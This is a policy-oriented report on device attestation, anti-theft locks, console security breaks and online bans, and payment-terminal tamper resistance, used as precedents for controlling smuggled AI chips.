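The key never leaves the phone, even in a backup, and it disappears if the user deletes the app. A thief who managed to extract one could impersonate only one app on one phone, whereas an Android batch key could be shared by 100,000 phones.

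### Counting keys to find a relay

A fraudster can set up one iPhone to obtain attestations and answer for altered copies of the app on other devices, possibly without extracting anything from it. Apple acknowledges this kind of relay. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations* (Lou), a discussion on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer confirmed that a second device cannot sign with the first one's key. The relaying phone therefore has to stay available and sign every protected request itself.

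Apple gives developers a risk figure that, like Google's hourly count of verdicts, should expose a phone that is attesting for many others. The developer's server sends Apple a receipt from the attestation, and Apple returns the approximate number of keys the app has created on that phone in the past 30 days.

The figure can also rise for innocent reasons. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* lists reinstalling the app, restoring the phone from a backup, and passing the phone to another user, all of which force the app to create a new key. Apple therefore tells developers to learn what is normal for their app and to investigate a spike rather than block the user outright.

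A fraudster could keep the count low by using one key for many copies of the app. But if those copies log in to different accounts, the server will find the same key under several accounts, which Apple says to check for. If they share an account, the counter will climb unusually fast. BMI's plans for the German identity wallet list large jumps in the counter as a possible sign of a relay. BMI is more critical of the risk figure, because Apple doesn't clearly define the figure or what level is suspicious, and because requesting it could help Apple track the wallet's users.

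### What an attestation leaves out

App Attest provides good evidence for the device claim but much weaker evidence about the operating system. Apple states in its *DeviceCheck* documentation that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". According to Apple, an altered app on an unmodified iPhone can't produce valid assertions, but someone who has modified the operating system might get around the restrictions. Apple considers this difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud.

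SwiftRocks' *App Attest*, a guide for app developers, accordingly warns against using the service to detect jailbreaking. BMI found no hardware-backed information about the model or system version on iPhones, unlike on Android phones. A server has to get this information from the operating system, which may give false answers if an attacker controls it. The German wallet's designers therefore plan to check for jailbreaking on iPhones as they do for rooting on Android.

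Apple extended App Attest to Macs this year, with macOS 27. Unlike iPhones, Macs have settings that let owners turn off some of the system's protections, so each App Attest key on a Mac has a policy that requires two of them. Full security mode verifies the operating system's integrity, and System Integrity Protection blocks unauthorised code and changes to system files. The certificate contains an encoded form of the policy, which the developer's server must compare with a single value that Apple publishes.

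If a fraudster turns off System Integrity Protection to alter both an app and the part of macOS that handles attestation, Apple says the server will receive the wrong policy value and can reject the Mac. This depends on the Secure Enclave enforcing the policy, as Apple says it does. If ordinary software merely reported the settings, a compromised system could report false ones. A developer on Apple's *App Attest & DeviceCheck* forum recently asked Apple whether the Secure Enclave enforces the policy or software only reports the settings.

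App Attest covers less software on the Mac than on the iPhone. An Apple engineer explained in *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27* that the Mac version works only for full apps, not background processes. In November a developer also reported that keys created on macOS 27.2.1 stopped working whenever the Mac restarted, which would make a legitimate customer's Mac look like a new device after every restart.

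### DeviceCheck's two bits

DeviceCheck is older and simpler than App Attest. Since 2017 Apple has stored two bits per device for each developer, which serve the same purposes as the three bits in Google's device recall. Like Google's, they survive reinstalling the app and erasing the phone, and they stay with the phone when its owner sells it.

To read or change the two bits that DeviceCheck stores for a phone, the app gets a short-lived token from the phone and passes it to the developer's server, which sends it to Apple. Apple's *Accessing and modifying per-device data* shows that the developer gets back only the two bits and the month in which they last changed. The developer can recognise a phone it flagged earlier without learning the phone's serial number or the user's name. All of the developer's apps share the same two bits, and Apple doesn't know what they mean.

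The token expires quickly, which is a problem when a developer discovers fraud late. In Apple's *App Attest & DeviceCheck Q&A* (2026), a developer complained that it could not flag abusers' phones because doing so required a fresh token, and most abusers had already abandoned their accounts by the time it identified them. Google's device recall allows some delay.

Resale creates the same unfairness as on Android. Apple makes the developer responsible for clearing the bits when a phone changes owners, according to Apple's *DCDevice*, but doesn't tell the developer about the sale. In practice, the developer can let old flags expire or rely on the new owner to complain.

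### Jailbroken phones and exempt devices

One visible benefit of Apple's control over the whole system is that iPhones have no counterpart to BMI's planned list of leaked Android keys. But the lack of known leaks is only modest evidence of security, because Apple reveals little about how the system works. In *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, a developer asked how Apple's server recognises a genuine app. The Apple support engineer who replied did not know, and could find nothing about App Attest in Apple's published security guide. Outsiders therefore have no detailed design to examine, though they can test what App Attest does.

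A flaw in older iPhones shows the risk of relying on one company's chips. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the permanent code that iPhones run first when they start. It affected models from the iPhone 4S (2011) to the iPhone X (2017), so the flaw had gone publicly undisclosed for about eight years. An attacker needed physical access to the phone. Apple had already removed the flaw from newer chips but could not fix the phones it had sold.

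Checkm8 did not by itself reveal the Secure Enclave's keys, but it made jailbreaking possible on those phones for as long as they lasted. Some of them can run App Attest. It is less clear whether a phone jailbroken this way can reliably obtain valid attestations. In June 2026, in the same discussion as Lou's, a developer asked Apple's engineers the general question about jailbreaking, but they answered a question about relays instead. Apple's warning about modified operating systems is reason enough for a bank to allow for the possibility that jailbroken phones might obtain valid attestations.

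An attacker may also be able to avoid the check. Apple tells developers to check first whether a device supports App Attest, and to provide an alternative if it doesn't. SwiftRocks tells iPhone developers to ignore this advice, because a jailbroken phone can easily be made to falsely report that it lacks support. Apple recommends treating devices that report no support as untrusted, limiting what they can do, and watching for a sudden increase in their number.

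A strict rule would exclude a few honest customers. One developer reported on Apple's forum that it registered about 70,000 keys after turning on App Attest in August 2026, but that an error rejected the keys of 30 users, roughly 0.01 per cent of those active. Some of their phones failed for weeks, even with new keys and after reinstalling the app. The developer was reluctant to exempt these users because an exemption would become "an obvious bypass path for bad actors". With so few failures, it could probably check those customers by hand, but this would be much harder for a service with a hundred million users.

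### Beeper Mini and the shared Macs

On 5 December 2023 a small company, Beeper, launched Beeper Mini, a $2-a-month app that let Android users send messages over iMessage, the messaging service Apple offers only on its own devices. Thousands of people relied on the identity of a few genuine machines to use it. The app stopped working three days later, and Apple said that it had blocked techniques that "exploit fake credentials" (Gurman, 2023, *Apple says it shut down the Beeper Mini app*).

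iMessage has its own registration system, separate from App Attest. When someone signs in, the device sends Apple registration data that identifies a real Mac or iPhone. Android phones have none, so Beeper supplied data from its own Macs. Beeper later admitted that thousands of its users had been sharing the same registration data, which made them "an easy target for Apple".

Beeper soon restored part of the service and suspended its subscription fee. Users could sign in with an Apple account but could no longer register their phone numbers, according to Android Central's *Beeper Mini is down for some after Apple vowed to protect iMessage*. Apple continued to block users in stages. 9to5Google reported that about 5 per cent of Beeper's users had lost iMessage on 13 December and more than 60 per cent on 17 December.

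In Beeper's *Moving Forward*, its chief executive, Eric Migicovsky, disputed the charge of fake credentials, saying that the registration data came from real Apple devices and was used by real people with real Apple accounts. The data was genuine, but it described a Mac in Beeper's possession while the person signing in was holding an Android phone, and this mismatch makes a relay deceptive. Apple also said that it was protecting users from spam and privacy risks, while Migicovsky suspected that it was protecting iPhone sales, but the technical contest would have been much the same either way.

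In its last attempt, on 21 December, Beeper spread the registrations across more devices. Users had to supply data from their own Mac or a friend's, and Beeper's tests suggested that 10 to 20 people could safely share one Mac. Those who wanted to use their phone number needed an old jailbroken iPhone, which could serve only one person. Beeper proposed to sell these phones for about $30 to $50 or rent them for a few dollars a month. The models it listed, from the iPhone 6s to the iPhone X, all had the checkm8 flaw. Beeper said it would not respond if Apple blocked this method too.

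Several users of the new method wrote under Beeper's announcement that a jailbroken iPhone had worked for hours or days before Apple's sign-in requests made the app unusable. In January 2024 AppleInsider's *Beeper mini users find Macs banned from iMessage network* described posts from people whose own Macs could no longer send iMessages after they had used them to register Beeper. These reports came from an internet forum, and Apple did not explain what it had done. If the reports were accurate, Apple was penalising the genuine machines behind a relay, including some whose owners had only meant to help a friend.

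Once each Mac could support only a few people, Beeper could no longer run a cheap mass service from its own machines, and it gave up within three weeks of the launch. A few determined users could still relay with their own hardware, but Apple didn't need to stop them to end the mass service. This may be enough for a service trying to limit widespread misuse, but it would not be enough for a regulator worried about a single large buyer, which can afford as many genuine machines as it needs.

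### Activation Lock and phone theft

Activation Lock goes further than the other systems because it stops the device itself from working. Apple introduced it with iOS 7 in September 2013. When an owner turns on Apple's service for finding lost devices, Apple records on its servers that the phone is linked to the owner's account. A thief can erase the phone, but an erased iPhone has to contact Apple before anyone can set it up, and Apple won't activate it without the owner's credentials.

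Activation Lock is the closest consumer equivalent of a licensed AI chip, which would work only for an approved customer. However, Apple checks the account when someone sets up the phone, and the phone then works indefinitely without another check, whereas a chip with an expiring licence would have to renew its permission. The owner can also release the phone at any time, so Activation Lock protects owners against thieves but would not stop an owner from selling to a forbidden buyer.

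Early figures showed thefts falling after Apple introduced Activation Lock. In June 2014 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, published police data for the first five months of that year. Robberies of Apple products in New York City had fallen by 19 per cent from the same months of 2013, and thefts of them from a person without force had fallen by 29 per cent. In the six months after Activation Lock appeared, iPhone robberies fell by 38 per cent in San Francisco and 24 per cent in London, compared with the six months before.

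Over the same period, robberies of all kinds in New York fell by 10 per cent and thefts from the person by 18 per cent, so roughly half of the fall in Apple robberies, and a larger share of the fall in Apple thefts, might have happened without the lock. The best evidence for an effect is that robberies and thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock at the time, rose by more than 40 per cent. Thieves seem to have moved to phones they could still sell, though Samsung's growing sales may explain part of the increase. If thieves did switch brands, the lock protected iPhone owners partly by shifting theft to owners of other phones.

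The comparisons for San Francisco and London are weaker because they compare one half of the year with the other, and street crime varies with the seasons. The officials who published the figures were also campaigning to make such locks compulsory. The effect is still plausible, and thefts continued to fall. In February 2015 officials reported that iPhone thefts had dropped by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York in the year after the lock's introduction. Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that thieves took 2.1 million phones in the United States in 2014, down from 3.1 million in 2013. The evidence supports a real reduction in iPhone theft, but not a precise estimate of how much of it Activation Lock caused.

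Phone theft continued, although by late 2025 practically every new smartphone had some kind of lock. London's police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, nearly three times as many as in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. In October 2025 they announced they had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in a year.

A locked phone still has a valuable screen, camera and circuit board. In 2025 the Financial Times traced phones stolen in Western countries to an electronics market in Shenzhen, where dealers could sell locked phones for parts. Apple had tried to reduce this trade in 2024 by extending Activation Lock to some components in iOS 18. If a repairer moves a part from a locked phone to another phone, the second phone restricts the part's calibration. This lowers the part's value but leaves some reason to steal phones.

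Other thieves go after the owner's credentials. Some watch a victim type a passcode in a bar before taking the phone, because for years the passcode was enough to change the Apple account password and remove the lock. In January 2024 Apple introduced an optional protection that requires a face or fingerprint scan and an hour's delay for such changes when the phone is away from familiar places. Other thieves pose as Apple and send the victim a message saying the missing phone has been found, with a link to a fake sign-in page. In September 2024 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced the closure of a service that sold this kind of phishing to people unlocking stolen phones of various makes. The service had about 483,000 victims.

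Activation Lock also affects legitimate recyclers. They receive working iPhones whose previous owners forgot to turn it off, and often have to break the phones up for parts, as the dealers in Shenzhen do.

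## Game consoles: secure hardware and online bans

Console makers have to protect a games console from its owner, who is the person most likely to attack it, whereas Activation Lock protects an iPhone's owner from thieves. Companies often sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back from games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Some owners also want to cheat in online games or run their own software, which hobbyists call homebrew.

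A console's owner can open it at home and work on it for years without the maker noticing. A company holding smuggled AI chips would be in much the same position, so consoles are a close technical precedent.

Secure hardware in game consoles has a mostly poor record against piracy. Tony Chen began working on ways to prevent cheating and piracy on Microsoft's Xbox in 2011, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every console from the first Atari until the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 to play pirated games. He thought those two had ended the trend, since both had lasted almost six years without being hacked this way. He overrated the PlayStation 4, because people were already playing pirated games on some PlayStation 4s by 2018. But the Xbox One's deepest defences held for another six years.

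### How the Xbox 360 fell

The original Xbox, released in 2001, stored its secret start-up code in one chip but sent it unencrypted to the processor, and a researcher intercepted it with simple custom hardware. For the Xbox 360, released in 2005, Microsoft put the first start-up code inside the processor and gave each console its own secret key. A small program called a hypervisor ran beneath the games and the operating system and blocked code without Microsoft's signature. Security updates also permanently changed fuses in the processor so that owners could not go back to an older version with known flaws.

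Hackers first got around these defences in 2006, without breaking any of them, by altering the disc drive's software so that it reported copied discs as genuine. The processor still ran approved software, but it relied on a component that the owner could change.

The hypervisor had a flaw too, which Microsoft fixed in January 2007. Two years later hackers found a way to make many consoles run the flawed version again, and Microsoft issued another update to stop them.

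Microsoft had no such remedy for the Reset Glitch Hack, which a hacker known as GliGli published in August 2011. During start-up, the Xbox 360 compared a hash of the next piece of code with the expected value. GliGli and a collaborator found that a very short electrical pulse at the right moment could make the processor accept code that should have failed this check. The pulse often failed, but a small added circuit board, or modchip, could keep restarting the console until a pulse worked. Sellers soon offered cheap modchips, so an owner needed some soldering skill but no understanding of the attack.

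Hackers took nearly six years to find this fault. Microsoft changed the start-up code and circuit boards of later consoles, but hackers adapted the attack to several of them.

This attack used an added board to exploit a weakness in how the Xbox 360's processor checked its code, so detecting every modchip would not have fixed the fault. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, object that papers proposing new ways to inspect circuit boards often cite console modchips as a reason, while research on board security rarely discusses implementation errors or security architecture.

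### The Xbox One's design

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013, on the assumption that the owner controlled everything outside the main chip. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a version of Chen's talk. Microsoft assumed that an owner might read or change data at the disc drive, the hard disk, the memory and even the chip's pins. The circuits inside the chip were so small, at 28 nanometres, that altering them would cost an owner far too much.

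The main chip contains a separate security processor, which starts first. It runs its first code from a boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite and which is the console's root of trust. The boot ROM decrypts the next piece of software and checks its signature before running it. The security processor records a hash of each stage, and fuses prevent the console from going back to versions that Microsoft has withdrawn.

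Each key is available only during the stage that needs it. The boot ROM uses a global key, which every console shares, and then makes it inaccessible until the next restart. A hacker who later takes over the operating system therefore can't read the key, even though it is still in the chip. The processor also decrypts each game and immediately re-encrypts it with a different key before storing it in memory, so an owner who taps the memory gets nothing useful.

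Microsoft needs a shared key to send the same encrypted software to every console. It also needs a key unique to each console, so that it can recognise that console online and so that secrets extracted from one console don't work on others.

Microsoft also tried to keep the boot ROM simple. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, it contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which engineers could review line by line. It checks two different signatures, pauses for random lengths of time so an attacker can't easily predict when a check will happen, and has no working debugging ports.

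Microsoft can replace most of the Xbox One's layers above the boot ROM, but it can't replace the boot ROM itself. The abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that breaking one version of the system software doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run later versions. Microsoft can therefore recover from such a break by issuing an update.

According to 3mdeb, Chen's team aimed to make modification cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than make it impossible. This figure makes most sense as a price per modified console, because a hacker may spend thousands of dollars finding the first attack, but the maker's main problem is other people copying it for the price of a modchip. Chen also described people who had bought several consoles, stripped chips layer by layer and worked out where to drill to defeat the protections, but few pirates would pay for such laboratory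 work.

Microsoft also gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console. Since 2016, anyone with a developer account has been able to switch an ordinary Xbox One into developer mode and run homebrew on it. In the Hacker News discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, one commenter recalled a Microsoft developer describing this as an intentional deterrent. The idea is plausible because skilled hobbyists have often broken a console's security to run their own programs, and pirates have then used the same exploits to run stolen games.

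### The break of March 2026

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed at RE//verse, a reverse engineering conference, that he could take control of the 2013 Xbox One's boot ROM with an attack he called Bliss. TechSpot compares it with the Reset Glitch Hack because both electrically cause a fault in a chip, but Bliss works at a deeper level.

Gaasedelen needed physical access to the console. He briefly disturbed the chip's power supply during start-up so that the processor skipped or garbled an instruction, and he had to succeed twice in one start-up. The first fault stopped the chip from turning on its memory protection. The second made the processor run data that he controlled, before it had checked any signatures.

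Each fault worked about once in a hundred attempts, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so both worked together about once in 10,000. At one restart per second, a success would take nearly three hours on average. Finding the right settings took millions of restarts. Microsoft had disabled the ports that engineers normally use to observe a chip, so Gaasedelen also had to build tools to infer what the processor was doing from indirect signs, such as its power use.

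Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes an attack that gives complete control of the console. The attacker can run unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and decrypt games and system software. Microsoft can't fix this with an update, because the fault is in the chip.

Bliss affects only the original hardware, and Microsoft had already strengthened later versions of the console. A slide in *Hardening With Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation (Weston, 2018), lists protection against such faults in the Xbox One X, a later model. The slide also repeats an old rule of computer security, that a computer is no longer yours if a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to it, and adds, "We aspire to do more".

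TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as impractical for widespread use. To make it practical, someone would have to turn it into a reliable modchip and sell it for a console that Microsoft no longer makes. People who want to study the system software or preserve old games are more likely to use it.

### Why the Xbox One lasted so long

Pure Xbox (2026) reports that it took more than 12 years to "properly hack" the Xbox One. This is good evidence that a company can build a mass-market device whose owners don't find a cheap way to break it during its commercial life. Millions of people had one at home, and hackers had learned from the Xbox 360 what to look for. An export regulator might also be satisfied with a defence that lasts until a chip is obsolete.

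The twelve years are weaker evidence of how hard the chip was to break. The fault that Gaasedelen used was there in 2013, and nobody knows how soon a well-paid team could have found it. If someone had found it earlier and kept quiet, the console would still have seemed secure. The public record mostly contains breaks that people chose to publish, and a smuggler or an intelligence service would have no reason to publish one.

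Hackers also had unusually little reason to break the Xbox One. Its developer mode satisfied many hobbyists, Microsoft released most of its own games for PCs as well, and pirates had more to gain from attacking the PlayStation 4, which sold about twice as many units. The Xbox One resisted attack for twelve years, but that doesn't predict how well AI chips would hold up, because smuggled AI servers can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives attackers a much stronger motive.

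Part of the system did not hold for the full twelve years. In 2024 a researcher known as carrot_c4k3 published an attack on the console's kernel, the core of its operating system. The attack gave owners some control over the part that runs apps, but it did not let them play pirated games, because games run in a separate, better-protected part. Microsoft fixed the flaw with an update. It had intended the disposable layers to work this way.

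### The PlayStation 5 boot keys

On 31 December 2025, somebody published what appeared to be the secret boot keys of Sony's five-year-old PlayStation 5, Notebookcheck reported. Copies quickly spread through forums and wikis. According to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, the keys let anyone try to decrypt and analyse the console's bootloader.

Sony uses the same boot keys in many consoles, so anyone who has the keys can read the bootloader on all of them without breaking into each one. The factory burns the keys into the main processor, where no update can change them. Sony can put different keys in future chips, but consoles already sold will still require software encrypted with the old ones.

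The leaked keys alone did not unlock a PlayStation 5 because they decrypt software but can't sign it. Sony encrypts the bootloader to stop people from reading it and signs it to stop them from replacing it. The console must contain the decryption key to start, but it needs only Sony's public key to check a signature, so the secret signing key can stay at Sony. A hacker with the leaked keys could therefore read the bootloader and look for mistakes, but the console would still reject an altered version.

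A leaked Android batch key is more dangerous than the PlayStation leak, which only gave hackers information that might make the next attack easier. A thief can use the batch key to sign false statements immediately.

Some hackers may have had this information for years. In November 2021 fail0verflow, a well-known console hacking group, announced that it had obtained the PlayStation 5's root decryption keys, but did not publish them. Sony therefore had some warning before the 2025 leak made such keys public.

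HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* predicted permanently jailbroken consoles, more piracy, and faster progress on emulators, which would let people play PlayStation 5 games on a PC. It also predicted that Sony would respond with legal threats, bans, and perhaps a new hardware version in 2026.

### The PlayStation 5 jailbreaks of 2026

Nine months after the leak, hackers released a powerful jailbreak called Relapse. As Harper (2026) describes it in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here*, the attack exploits a flaw in the console's web browser and then one in the kernel, so it doesn't need the leaked boot keys. Harper still presents Relapse as the culmination of work that the leaked keys set off. The keys may have helped hackers understand the console, but hackers had already jailbroken PlayStation 5s running older software, starting in 2022, without a public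 leak.

Poor handling of bug reports may have mattered more. In *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, Parreno (2026) writes that a hacker called Jordy had found two memory flaws and reported them to HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for such discoveries. HackerOne replied that someone else had already reported them, so Jordy would get no reward. Jordy then announced that an attack using the flaws would soon be public.

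Relapse worked on system software from version 7.00 to 13.60. Sony had released version 14.00, which blocked it, only about two weeks earlier. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) noted that most PlayStation 5s then in shops still had vulnerable software. The jailbreak took less than a minute and could apparently run pirated copies of *Marvel's Wolverine*, released on 15 September.

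An update repairs a software flaw only if the owner installs it. Most phone users want security updates, but a console owner who wants pirated games has a strong reason to refuse them. Sony therefore had to discourage refusal by withholding new games and access to its online service, the PlayStation Network, from consoles with old software.

In October a Reddit user showed that a PS5 running system software version 14.00 could no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network. SecurityDog (2026) reported in *Jailbreak-PS5 verliert offenbar den PSN-Zugang, was geht noch?* that Sony apparently required version 14.10, though Sony had not confirmed this. Guyot (2026) pointed out in *À un mois de GTA VI, Sony place les possesseurs de PS5* that owners then had to choose between the jailbreak and the network. The same choice seemed likely for *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

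Hackers kept working on the new versions. One of them, Gezine, showed a console with version 14.10 displaying a menu that Sony reserves for developers' machines. SecurityDog (2026) explained in *PS5 Firmware 14.10 zeigt Debug Settings, was heißt das für GTA 6?* that this was still far from a usable jailbreak. Gezine said the old way of copying games off the console no longer seemed to work, and suspected that copying them would now require another flaw, in the hypervisor.

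Sony released PS5 version 14.20 on about 21 October. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) reports that within hours a hacker claimed to have run unauthorised code on it, but only as an ordinary program, not in the kernel. Headlines about such claims can make each new version look broken at once, even though the console's more important defences may still be intact.

Sony also tried to stop unauthorized game distribution. An app called Overdrive, which imitated Sony's online shop and let people download games for free, disappeared within a day. Harper attributes this to a legal demand, but SecurityDog treats that explanation as an unconfirmed suspicion and adds that copies of the app soon appeared.

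When *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out on 19 November, shop copies required version 14.23 of the PS5 system software. A week later, Matteo (2026), in *GTA 6 tournerait déjà sur des PS5 jailbreakées*, described a two-minute Reddit video that seemed to show the game running on version 13.40. Other users claimed success on versions 11.60 and 13.60. Somebody had apparently extracted a decrypted copy and adapted it to consoles running older versions.

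These claims come from an enthusiasts' forum, but they are consistent with where each check runs. Sony runs the network's check on its own servers, which the console's owner can't alter. The console itself enforces the game's version requirement, so a person with a jailbreak can remove it once somebody has decrypted the game.

The forced updates also annoyed honest customers. *PS5's War Against Jailbreaks Triggers Fresh Wave of Criticism* (Barker, 2026) quotes players who resented having to update before playing a game they had bought on disc. Barker replies that consoles have worked this way for well over a decade and that discs often carry the necessary update. Barker still expects more frequent updates to make the console less convenient for everyone, and blames the pirates.

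### Console certificates and the bans of November 2009

A company that can't prevent owners from modifying their consoles can still keep those consoles off its network, provided it can recognise each one. Each Xbox 360 left the factory with its own certificate and secret key, which identified it to Microsoft's online service, Xbox Live. Players signed in separately with an account, so Microsoft could ban the account, the console or both.

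In November 2009, around the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, Microsoft banned many modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live. It said only that they were a small percentage of the consoles on the service, which had about 20 million members. Press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million, or roughly 3 to 5 per cent if each member had one console.

Microsoft banned the consoles but generally left their owners' accounts alone. A player could buy another Xbox 360 for about $200 and sign in to the same account, keeping their friends, achievements and purchases. For people who wanted to keep playing online, the ban was close to a fixed fine. Those willing to stay offline could keep using the old console for pirated games, though some reported that it would no longer install games on its hard drive.

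Many owners of banned consoles also tried to recover some of the cost by selling them. Advertisements for used Xbox 360s multiplied after the bans, and some sellers didn't mention that the console was banned. A buyer who didn't test it online before paying could end up with a console banned for something the seller had done.

Unlike a console ban, an account ban follows the player to any console and can take away years of purchases. However, a player with little to lose can open a new account on the same machine. Banning both the account and the console stops players from returning by replacing only one of them, but it makes a mistaken ban more damaging.

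| Measure | What the player loses | Cheapest way round it | Others it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Purchases, friends and subscriptions on every console | Open a new account | The victim of a stolen account |
| Console ban | Online use of that console with any account | Use another console, or another console's identity | The next owner |
| Refusing old software | Online use until the owner updates | Play offline | Honest owners who don't want the update |

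Harper warns that Sony can permanently ban both accounts and hardware on the PlayStation 5. PlayGround.ru's *Сообщается о блокировке взломанных консолей PS5 и связанных с ними учётных записей* reported in October that hacked consoles and their linked accounts were losing access when they connected to the internet. But Matteo (2026), in *Les joueurs sur PS5 jailbreakée risquent gros*, traces the concern to one user's testimony. The evidence that Sony refuses old software is stronger than the evidence that it has carried out a mass ban like Microsoft's.

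### The trade in console identities

A console ban works only if a modified machine can't pass itself off as another one. A modified Xbox 360 often could, because hackers with full control of a console could read its secret key and certificate and replace them with those of another. A market developed for keys and certificates from unbanned consoles, some of which were broken.

This was key theft, and Microsoft's server received a valid certificate from the wrong machine. The damage was smaller than with a leaked Android batch key, because each identity belonged to one Xbox 360 and Microsoft could ban it without affecting 100,000 honest customers. A seller could offer the same identity to several people, but Microsoft might then see it in more than one place at once and ban it.

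The supply of console identities was still large, because Microsoft had sold tens of millions of Xbox 360s and even one with a broken disc drive or screen connector could have a usable identity. For a determined cheat, the cost of a ban fell from the price of another console to the price of another identity. If that identity came from a console still in use, its user could also lose access because of the cheat's behaviour.

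Besides checking certificates, Microsoft's Xbox Live could send a console a challenge whose answer depended on the protected software in its memory, which is a form of attestation. Some sellers responded with "stealth servers", paid services that supplied the answer an unmodified console would have given. The modified console thus had a valid identity but sent false information about its software, and the customer did not need to understand how any of this worked.

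Broken AI chips could become valuable for the same reason if their keys still worked. The operator of a chip register would need to record when a chip is scrapped and revoke its key. Otherwise, a smuggler could buy a dead chip's identity and use it for a working chip.

### Nintendo's bans and second-hand buyers

Nintendo's Switch, released in 2017, was hacked in a similar way to the Xbox One, but much earlier and with an attack that was much cheaper to repeat. In April 2018 researchers published Fusée Gelée, an attack on the permanent start-up code in the console's Nvidia processor. Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles by the end of March and could not fix them with an update. It fixed the flaw in new machines later that year. The attack needed physical access, but an owner could do it with a cable and a cheap connector, without 10,000 attempts or a laboratory.

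Nintendo still controlled access to its online network. Each Switch has its own certificate, as each Xbox 360 did, and each genuine game cartridge has one too. Downloaded games come with signed proof of purchase. Nintendo can therefore check the identities of both the console and the game when a player goes online. If the same cartridge certificate appears on two consoles at once, at least one of them is probably using a copy.

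Nintendo usually responds to modified consoles and copied games by banning the console. The owner can still play offline and can use the same account on another Switch, but the banned console can't play online or use Nintendo's shop.

The Switch 2 went on sale on 5 June 2025, and within two weeks owners were reporting online bans after using the MIG Switch, a cartridge that holds copies of games. Some said they had copied only games they owned. Nintendo had changed its American user agreement in May to let it make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the owner broke the rules. Owners said the banned consoles still worked offline, though press reports called them "bricked".

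Checking cartridges can also get innocent buyers banned. If someone copies a game, sells the original and keeps playing the copy, Nintendo sees the same certificate in two places. It cannot immediately tell the pirate from the buyer, who has a genuine cartridge and an unmodified console. In the summer of 2025 a Switch 2 owner reported a ban after playing four used games bought through Facebook. Nintendo lifted the ban after the owner supplied photographs of the cartridges and the seller's advertisement.

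Another buyer reported getting a Switch 2 from a large American shop and finding that Nintendo had already banned it, apparently because an earlier customer had used and returned it. The console looked new, and nothing on the box could have revealed the ban. These individual stories from internet forums show that a machine ban can reach the wrong person through the sale of the machine or of something the machine checks, but they don't show how often this happens.

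A public service for looking up bans would help buyers of used consoles, much as phone buyers can check whether a handset is on a list of stolen ones. An appeal process also helps, but an ordinary buyer may not have kept a photograph of the advertisement as evidence. Companies that buy used AI chips would need ways to check a chip's history and to appeal.

### Playing offline

All of these bans work only if the owner wants something from the network. A ban removes most of the console's value for a player who mainly enjoys online matches, but someone who plays pirated single-player games may never notice it, and can avoid detection by keeping the console offline. That is why Sony's updates could cut jailbroken PlayStation 5s off from its network, yet people apparently still played *Grand Theft Auto VI* on them.

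A data centre that trains AI models would be closer to the offline player, because its chips can work without any service from their maker. Banning a chip from its maker's network would matter only if the owner needed updates or support, or if the chip were built to stop working without regular permission.

Console makers are gaining more power over offline players as games come to depend on the network. SecurityDog notes that some games may not start on a disconnected PlayStation 5 if the console can't check their digital licences. Many Switch 2 games come on "game-key cards", which don't contain the game and only let the buyer download it, so a banned console can't install them. Barker reports that Sony plans to stop making game discs in 2028, after which players will have to get new PlayStation games online.

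## Payment terminals: certified tamper resistance and continuous monitoring

A merchant's card terminal mostly protects data that belongs to other people. It handles customers' card details and PINs, and it holds secret keys for the merchant's bank. Unlike many owners of games consoles, most merchants don't want to tamper with their own device. But a dishonest employee can spend all night alone with a terminal, and a thief can pose as a repair engineer to get access to one.

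Banks therefore don't rely on the terminal alone. The terminal has to pass laboratory tests under the rules of the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which Visa, Mastercard and other card companies founded in 2006. Banks also check merchants, search payment records for signs of fraud and settle by contract who bears the losses.

### How a terminal protects its keys

Sensors inside a dedicated terminal detect attempts to open or drill it. Lifting the case may release a switch, and a drill may break a fine mesh of wires. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), version 6.1 of the terminal standard, requires a terminal that detects tampering to erase its sensitive data immediately and stop working. A small battery keeps the sensors running when the terminal is unplugged. A hard knock or a flat battery can therefore wipe an honest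 merchant's terminal, which then needs new keys. A false alarm would cost more in the similar enclosures that engineers have proposed for AI chips.

The merchant's bank, called the acquirer, infers a terminal's condition from its keys, since a terminal usually doesn't send a signed statement about its software as a phone does. If the terminal can still encrypt a PIN in a form that the acquirer's equipment can process, its sensors have presumably not detected an attack. This is close to the device claim in attestation, but if an attacker gets past the sensors, the terminal will still appear uncompromised. The terminal also tests its own software when it starts and at least once a day, and accepts only authenticated updates.

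Acquirers traditionally load a terminal's first secret key in a secure facility, where two or more people must cooperate and each knows only part of the key. Many terminals can also receive keys remotely, using a public key that the manufacturer has certified.

A common method, derived unique key per transaction, then gives every payment a key of its own:

1. The acquirer keeps a base key, *B*, in protected equipment.
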